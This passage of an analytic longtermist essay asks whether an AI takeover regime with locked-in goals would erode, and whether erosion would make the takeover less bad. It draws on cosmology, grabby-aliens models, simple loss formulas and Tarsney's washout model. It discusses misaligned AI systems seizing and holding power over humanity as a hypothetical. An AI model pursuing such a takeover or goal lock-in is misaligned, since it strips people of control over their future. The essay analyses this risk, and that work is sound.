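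A central power could try to gather its stars before they moved out of reach. Centauri Dreams' *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival* describes calculations by the physicist Dan Hooper, who considered a civilisation that uses the energy of stars to move them to a central location, at top speeds of 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the speed of light. This would keep more stars together, but some are so distant that the expansion of the universe would carry them out of reach first, and others would stop being useful during the trip.

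These dates depend on cosmology that may change. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) warns that a revision of the standard model could shift its settlement timeline dramatically. In 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies reported hints that the force driving the acceleration may be weakening. If it weakened enough, the groups might stay in contact for much longer, which would help both a central power and its enemies.

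### Meeting aliens

Hanson bases his claim that a regime from Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years on a model of how civilisations spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson, starts from the possibility that intelligent life appears only after several very unlikely steps. If there are *n* such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time *t* grows roughly as *t<sup>n</sup>*. With six steps, a planet ten times as old as Earth would be a million times as likely to have completed them. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most intelligent life should appear far in the future.

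Humans therefore seem to have arrived very early. The paper explains this by proposing that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. They eventually leave no room for newcomers, so any species that sees an empty sky must have appeared before that happened.

The model has three parameters, each uncertain by a factor of about four. Hanson and his co-authors estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by assuming that humanity arose at a typical time for one. They infer that expansion is fast, because slower aliens would probably already be visible, whereas very fast ones would arrive soon after their light did. They estimate that humanity's descendants could meet grabby aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

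That estimate assumes that humans appeared surprisingly early. If planets around small stars rarely support life, humans may not be early, and no deadline is needed to explain when they appeared. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a separate doubt, that machines might spread without making changes large enough to see from far away. In that case, seeing no such changes is weaker evidence that nobody is coming.

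MacAskill informally estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth disappeared. This suggests that an AI regime might have neighbours, but the estimate doesn't cover when they would arrive or which side would be stronger.

Meeting aliens would not necessarily end the regime either. If they were much more powerful, they might destroy it or force it to change. But if defence was easier than attack by then, the two sides might simply stop expanding where they met. The loud-aliens paper estimates that each grabby civilisation will end up controlling between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and a regime that could no longer expand could still use all of its galaxies for its goal. Hanson's billion years is therefore a rough estimate of when the regime would face a new danger, which it might survive.

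### When usable energy runs out

A regime that survived every encounter would still have a limited supply of energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic note that star formation within galaxies winds down over one to ten billion years. The last small stars will burn out in about a hundred trillion years, but a regime could last longer by removing hydrogen from stars and storing it. The hydrogen in the Sun contains enough fusion energy to supply humanity's present energy use for about 10<sup>24</sup> years, ten billion times as long as the stars will shine, though it may not be possible to store the fuel safely for that long.

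Sandberg and colleagues also argue that a civilisation could do more computation with the same energy by waiting, perhaps up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. In 2019 Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that there is no need to wait, because a computer can already get rid of its waste heat in other ways that are just as efficient. In either case, the regime's total amount of computation would be limited.

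Error correction also uses energy, because resetting a faulty bit erases information. A regime that ran out of energy could not repair its stored goal or pursue it. This limit is real, but it adds very little support to the case against permanent lock-in. Any other civilisation would run out in the same way, so people would gain nothing from the regime's end.

### Division without an end

Distance and cosmic expansion mostly divide a regime, making it much harder for one central power to keep a galaxy, or many galaxies, to exactly the same goal. But they also stop a failure in one part of the regime from spreading to all the others.

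Suppose a regime has settled a thousand groups of galaxies, and each group has a 60% chance of keeping the original goal until its energy runs out. If the groups drift independently, it is practically certain that some will keep the goal and others will lose it, with about 600 still having it at the end. If they all share the same hidden flaw instead, there is a 60% chance that every group keeps the goal and a 40% chance that none does. The expected share is 60% in both cases, so separation makes the outcome less uniform but doesn't by itself make the goal less likely to last.

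In either case, the singleton would end once its parts could no longer communicate, but value lock-in wouldn't necessarily end with it. The 400 groups that drifted might have come to value beauty or prime numbers instead of output, and people in those places might have no more say than before.

A race to settle space is more dangerous to the original goal because it can replace that goal across most of the settled universe, but it can only happen before the stars have owners who can defend them. Stronger aliens could end the regime later, probably after hundreds of millions of years. Running out of energy is the only one of these limits that no regime could escape under known physics.

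## Whether eventual erosion would make an AI takeover less bad

A regime could fall long before its energy ran out. Suppose the AI systems in the factory world lose control after a million years, because their goals drift, a rival displaces them or something unexpected destroys them. If civilisation then lasts another 999 million years, they will have ruled for a thousandth of the future. It doesn't follow that the takeover was only a thousandth as bad as a permanent one.

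That would be right if the takeover's effects washed out, meaning that the long-run future ended up the same as if the takeover had never happened. But an order can end without its effects washing out. The Western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, and roughly 900 million people still grow up speaking languages descended from Latin. Forethought gives a future example. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, the winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future was.

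In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can be justified in believing that anything they do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. One of his reasons is that people can't tell which actions would help, even when the action is preventing nuclear war or human extinction. On this view, an AI takeover might be terrible for those who lived through it but have no predictable importance a billion years later. Since this reason concerns only what people can know, the takeover might still change the far future enormously, in a direction nobody could predict.

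The opposing view is that an AI takeover would be nearly as bad even if AI rule eventually eroded, because whatever followed might be no better and some of the losses would be irreversible.

### A simple model of the loss

Give each part of the future a score, from 0 if it is worthless to 1 if it is as good as it could be. Let *p* be the average score to expect if humans keep control, *q* the average score to expect after the lock-in ends, and *f* the share of the future that the lock-in takes up. If the locked-in period is worth nothing, a takeover lowers the expected score from *p* to *q*(1 − *f*), so

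loss = *p* − *q*(1 − *f*)

Take the regime that rules for a thousandth of the future, so *f* = 0.001, and suppose that *p* = 0.5. If whatever follows is nearly worthless, with *q* = 0.05, the loss is about 0.45. If what follows is as good as human control would have been, with *q* = 0.5, the loss is about 0.0005. These numbers, like the others in the table, are only an illustration:

| Share of the future that is locked in | Loss if *q* = 0.05 | Loss if *q* = 0.25 | Loss if *q* = 0.5 |
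|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 (permanent) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Erosion reduces the loss from a permanent lock-in by a fraction *q*(1 − *f*)/*p*, which is at most *q*/*p* however soon the regime falls. When *q* is 0.05, for example, cutting the lock-in from half the future to a thousandth of it barely reduces the loss. A sceptic who shows that AI rule would end early has therefore shown that *f* is small, but must also argue that *q* is close to *p* to conclude that little would be lost.

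The locked-in period might not be worth exactly nothing. In Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, the value of the future is a sum over time,

*V* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*(*t*) *N*(*t*) *Q*(*t*)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance that civilisation reaches time *t*, *N*(*t*) the expected number of beings who matter morally at that time, and *Q*(*t*) the average value of their lives. An asteroid that killed everyone would reduce *P* to zero. An AI takeover might leave both *P* and *N* high, if AI systems matter morally, and mainly change *Q*. If the AI systems in the factory world enjoyed making goods, even a permanent lock-in would cost less than 0.5.

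Misaligned AIs might also cause great suffering. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) argues that an AI system intelligent enough to take over the world wouldn't just fill it with paper clips. It would want to do science, which might include experiments on creatures that can feel, and its factories would need huge numbers of workers, which might be able to suffer.

If the locked-in period scores −*s*, the loss becomes *p* − *q*(1 − *f*) + *fs*. With *s* = 1, a lock-in that takes up a thousandth of the future adds only 0.001 to the loss, which triples it when *q* is 0.5 and hardly changes it when *q* is 0.05. But a lock-in that takes up half the future makes the loss 0.75 even when *q* is 0.5, which is worse than having no future. Ending the regime a year earlier is also worth more. When *q* is 0.05, it is worth 21 times as much as it would be if the locked-in period scored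 zero.

The score could go far below −1 if the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good. At −1,000, a lock-in that took up a thousandth of the future would add one point to the loss, twice what humans could have expected to achieve. Baum and colleagues note that ethical theories disagree about how much weight to give suffering compared with happiness.

Erosion could also make a takeover worse. If a painless but worthless regime gave way to a future full of suffering, with *q* = −0.2, the loss would be about 0.7, compared with 0.5 if the regime lasted forever.

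### Events that cancel the difference

Tarsney models washing out in detail. He asks whether a million dollars is better spent on reducing existential risk or on public health, where he assumes it would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. In his model, the world a thousand years from now is either in some target state or not. In his main example, the target state is that an intelligent civilisation exists.

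The difference lasts until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event. A negative one, such as a self-destructive war, takes the world out of the target state. A positive one puts the world into it, as when a new intelligent species evolves or aliens arrive. After either kind of event, it no longer matters, at least in expectation, which state the world started in. The expected benefit of the money is

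Δ × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> [*v*<sub>e</sub> + *v*<sub>s</sub> *n*(*s*(*t* − *t*<sub>l</sub>))] *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*

Here Δ (Tarsney's *p*) is how much the money raises the chance of starting in the target state. Time *t* runs from that start until *T*, when the last stars burn out. Being in the target state is worth *v*<sub>e</sub> a year on Earth and *v*<sub>s</sub> a year at each settled star. Settlement begins at time *t*<sub>l</sub> and spreads at speed *s*, and *n* is the number of stars within the distance settlement has reached. Nullifying events happen at a rate of *r* a year, so *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> is the chance that none has happened by time *t*.

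Using mostly cautious values for the other parameters, Tarsney finds that reducing existential risk does more good than public health if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. If civilisation never leaves the solar system, the threshold falls to about one event every 83 million years. If it does settle space and events occur once every 100,000 years, nearly all of the benefit comes within about the first million years.

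The target state can also be a set of values or institutions, so the model can describe an AI takeover by treating human control as the target state. Suppose human control scores 0.5 and AI rule scores 0. If *r* is one in a million a year, the difference lasts a million years on average, so the loss in a billion-year future is about 0.0005. The simpler model gives the same loss when *q* equals *p*. The two models agree because a nullifying event, by definition, leaves the world no worse off than if the takeover had never happened.

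The fall of an AI regime needn't be a nullifying event. Suppose regimes fall about once every million years, but only one fall in a thousand leads to a future as good as human control would have been, and every regime before then is worthless. Nullifying events then happen once in a billion years on average, and the loss over the billion-year future is about 0.32. The world could go through hundreds of rulers and still be much worse off because of the first takeover.

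Tarsney's negative events also close the gap, but they do so by making the outcome under human control worse. If people would have lost their own values by then, the takeover stops making a difference. In the simpler model, this lowers *p* instead of raising *q*.

### What could replace a failed lock-in

Erosion might not make a takeover less bad if the regime's goals drifted at random. Tarsney mentions a case in which a society's moral quality is equally likely to rise or fall by one step in each period. A society that starts one step higher than another will then, on average, be one step higher at every later time. Random drift makes both futures less predictable, but their averages would converge only if something pulled every society towards the same level.

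An AI system is also unlikely to drift into human values by luck, because goals can differ in many ways at once. On a flat grid, a walker who moves at random is certain to reach any given point eventually. On a three-dimensional grid, a walker who starts one step from the target has about a 34% chance of ever reaching it, and in eight dimensions the chance is about 7%. An AI system that drifted away from valuing output would probably never come to value what people value, and if it did, it would probably drift away again. This keeps *q* low if few goals lead to a good future, but it matters much less if many do.

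Competition might instead leave agents that care only about spreading. Then *q* would be about zero if they weren't conscious, and could be negative if they were, because, as Tomasik suggests, some of the programs useful to any advanced AI might be able to suffer. But competition strong enough to defeat AI rulers who controlled the whole Earth would probably have defeated people as well, so *p* would be low too and little would be lost in the takeover.

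More hopefully, the next rulers might work out what is morally right and do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether people with power would converge on accurate moral views and act on them. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper thought even a dictator would have a good chance of doing this. If nearly every capable reasoner would do this, an AI regime's successors would too, and *q* would be close to *p*.

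This hope has some basis. People who disagree about whether euthanasia should be legal may disagree only about what would happen if it were, and AI systems could help settle such questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect computation to become so cheap that each person could run billions of simulations of themselves thinking about ethics for millions of years.

But they doubt that all this thinking would lead to the same conclusions. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Almost everyone today agrees that health is good, partly because it helps with nearly any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can both support better hospitals. But with enough power, the first might turn every life into constant bliss, and the second would object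 that people in that state hardly want anything.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The US government pushed the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy. In 1890 the Church's president said he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People who had lost all their power couldn't put that kind of pressure on an AI regime's successors.

The successors would also need the right motive. A person can want to help the poor, and believe that this is the best thing to do, without caring about doing whatever is best, so a new argument about what is best would not change their behaviour. Tomasik makes a similar point about superintelligent AI, noting that many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral facts exist. Any moral facts may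 be too alien to motivate those who discover them, and without such facts, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same specific values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is most likely to come from trade between people who care about what is best and people who mostly want other things. An AI takeover would leave the first group owning nothing they could trade, and the regime's fall would make such trade possible again only if some of the new rulers happened to care about what is best. This is a reason to think *q* would be lower than *p* even if human beings never came to agree.

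*p* may still be low. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be, and he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of these arguments. An AI takeover would destroy less value if little was expected from human control. If *p* were 0.07 and *q* were 0.05, for example, a short lock-in that was merely worthless would reduce expected value by only about 0.02.

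If the regime's machines all failed after people had died out, another species might build a civilisation on Earth. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that one would if humans went extinct and most other mammals survived. If that chance is 50%, and there is also a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no species from Earth did, there is a 25% chance that nobody replaces humanity. Someone who expects the replacements to do as well as people would have done should therefore think human extinction a quarter as bad as it would be if nobody replaced humanity.

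An AI takeover leaves less chance for successors to evolve on Earth. A regime that covered the planet with factories might leave no mammals to evolve, and one that lasted a billion years might leave too little time before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable. Aliens would then be the more likely replacement. Tomasik finds it plausible that humans are more compassionate than the average civilisation, though he admits that people tend to prefer the morals they grew up with. Aliens might also lose control to AI systems. If their civilisations were as good as human ones but half of them had already lost control to worthless AI regimes, *q* would be 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and even a very short lock-in on Earth would mean a loss of about 0.25.

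### What erosion could not give back

Humanity is the replacement most likely to bring *q* close to *p*. People survive in the factory world, and their descendants might take back the power stations and rebuild if the AI systems failed completely. A regime that had killed everyone would rule this out unless later rulers had kept human DNA and records of human culture and wanted to bring people back, and even that would not undo the killings.

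Those deaths barely affect the loss model's result, because eight billion lives are a tiny part of a billion-year future. Baum and colleagues explain that some ethical theories instead value the survival and flourishing of humanity itself, and others count only the people who already exist. On the first view, a wonderful civilisation of intelligent octopuses would not make up for human extinction. On the second, a takeover that killed everyone alive today would be just as bad whether the regime collapsed in a century or lasted a billion years.

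Resources can be lost for good too, so measuring *f* in years can be misleading. A regime that ruled for a thousandth of the time might burn 60% of the hydrogen that later civilisations could have used. That would put *f* closer to 0.6 than to 0.001. Even if its successors made equally good use of what was left, with *p* and *q* both at 0.5, the loss would be 0.3 instead of 0.0005.

The opposite error is also possible. Sittler notes that a civilisation spreading through space can grow at most with the cube of time. If it did, the first tenth of its expansion would contain only 0.01% of all the life lived during that expansion. A regime that ruled for the first tenth and then fell, without having touched the resources of other stars, would have used up very little of what the future could contain.

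The expansion of the universe would carry only a tiny share of the galaxies out of reach during a million-year delay, but aliens might have claimed some of the rest, and the AI regime's successors might be unable to take those galaxies from them. If the regime had stayed on Earth and left good records, its successors could inherit nearly everything else, including the unused hydrogen, the empty star systems and a million years of science, though they would still have to want to use it well.

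### A problem for people who fear only extinction

Many people who doubt that anyone can shape the far future make an exception for human extinction, since a species that has died out can't recover. They conclude that preventing extinction matters much more than improving the future people will have if they survive. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that AI takeover doesn't fit this exception, because AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own.

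Anyone who thinks that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one, but that nobody can predict or influence how good a civilisation will be, loses the usual long-term reason to fear an AI takeover. They can still oppose it because it might kill everyone alive. But to say that it would be bad for the far future, they have to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one and stay worse. MacAskill suspects that most people do think this, but he sees no strong reason to accept that judgement while refusing to judge whether the long-run future would be better under American or Chinese domination.

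One possible answer is that human futures resemble each other far more than they resemble a future under AI rule. Drift might then erase the difference between two human governments, as their descendants moved through the same range of human values, without ever bringing an AI regime into that range. This position is coherent, but it requires drift large enough to erase every lasting difference between human societies and too small to erase the difference between people and AI systems. MacAskill also thinks human futures probably vary dramatically in value, even when they seem equally easy to imagine today.

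A sceptic who thinks drift would fully undo an AI takeover has a similar problem, because the same drift would presumably undo democracy, human rights and everything else people might hope to pass on. Baum and colleagues say that if long-term trajectories "will be the same either way", people should concentrate on improving lives in the near term.

### Whether preventing drift could be more dangerous

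If the future would be poor even after a lock-in eroded, people have good reason to prevent the takeover, and perhaps to guard against value drift of every kind. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* proposes some ways to do this. International norms might stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. A "long reflection", lasting centuries if necessary, would let people in a safe world debate what a good society is before they settled space or fixed their values. MacAskill admits that this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in.

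Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* warns that a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection and limit competition between nations would also be strong enough to take over and lock in its own values. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if central powers regulated competition than if competition ran its course. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, so he expects little benefit from taking this risk.

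Suppose, in the loss model, that an AI takeover would mean a loss of 0.45 and that a central power would reduce the chance of one by 5 percentage points. The power would then prevent an expected loss of 0.0225. If it also had a 10% chance of permanently fixing mediocre human values, with a score of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected loss from that would be 0.04, and people would be better off without the power. With a 3% chance, the expected loss would be only 0.012, and the power would be worth having. These figures are invented, but they show that Hanson's conclusion depends on how likely a protective government is to become a permanent one.

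The arguments that AI lock-in would erode also apply to a world government set up to prevent an AI takeover. Someone who thinks that no AI regime could keep its values for long should expect a world government to lose its values too, especially if mortal people ran it. And if AI systems could preserve their own values for a billion years, they could probably do the same for a human government that had learned to control them. Erosion therefore makes such a government less dangerous, but it also makes the takeover that the government is supposed to prevent less bad, provided that what follows is good.

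The main reply to Hanson is that human values would drift too if nobody restrained competition. MacAskill warns that without restraint, "the forces of cultural evolution would dictate how the future goes". Tomasik adds that people might fail to keep their goals as they modified themselves. He also reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that even a single AI system ruling Earth might fear competition from aliens and hurry to build more powerful successors without checking their goals. A human government that relied on AI systems might face the same pressure. In an example calculation, Tomasik assumes a 50% chance that forces without human compassion would end up controlling a civilisation that spread from Earth, and he thinks the figure could plausibly be higher.

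If there were a 50% chance that human control would drift into a future worth only 0.05, *p* would fall from 0.5 to 0.275. A short AI lock-in followed by an equally poor future would then cost about 0.225 instead of 0.45. The takeover would still be a great loss, but half of the original loss would be expected even without it.

People also disagree about whether drift is bad. Hanson thinks many people want to limit competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. Someone who doesn't mind if distant descendants want very different things may give *p* a high score despite the drift, and may not think much worse of whatever follows an AI regime. But people who see any change from present values as a loss will give both futures a low score. An AI takeover that eventually ends looks worst to those who expect human values to improve and AI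 values not to.
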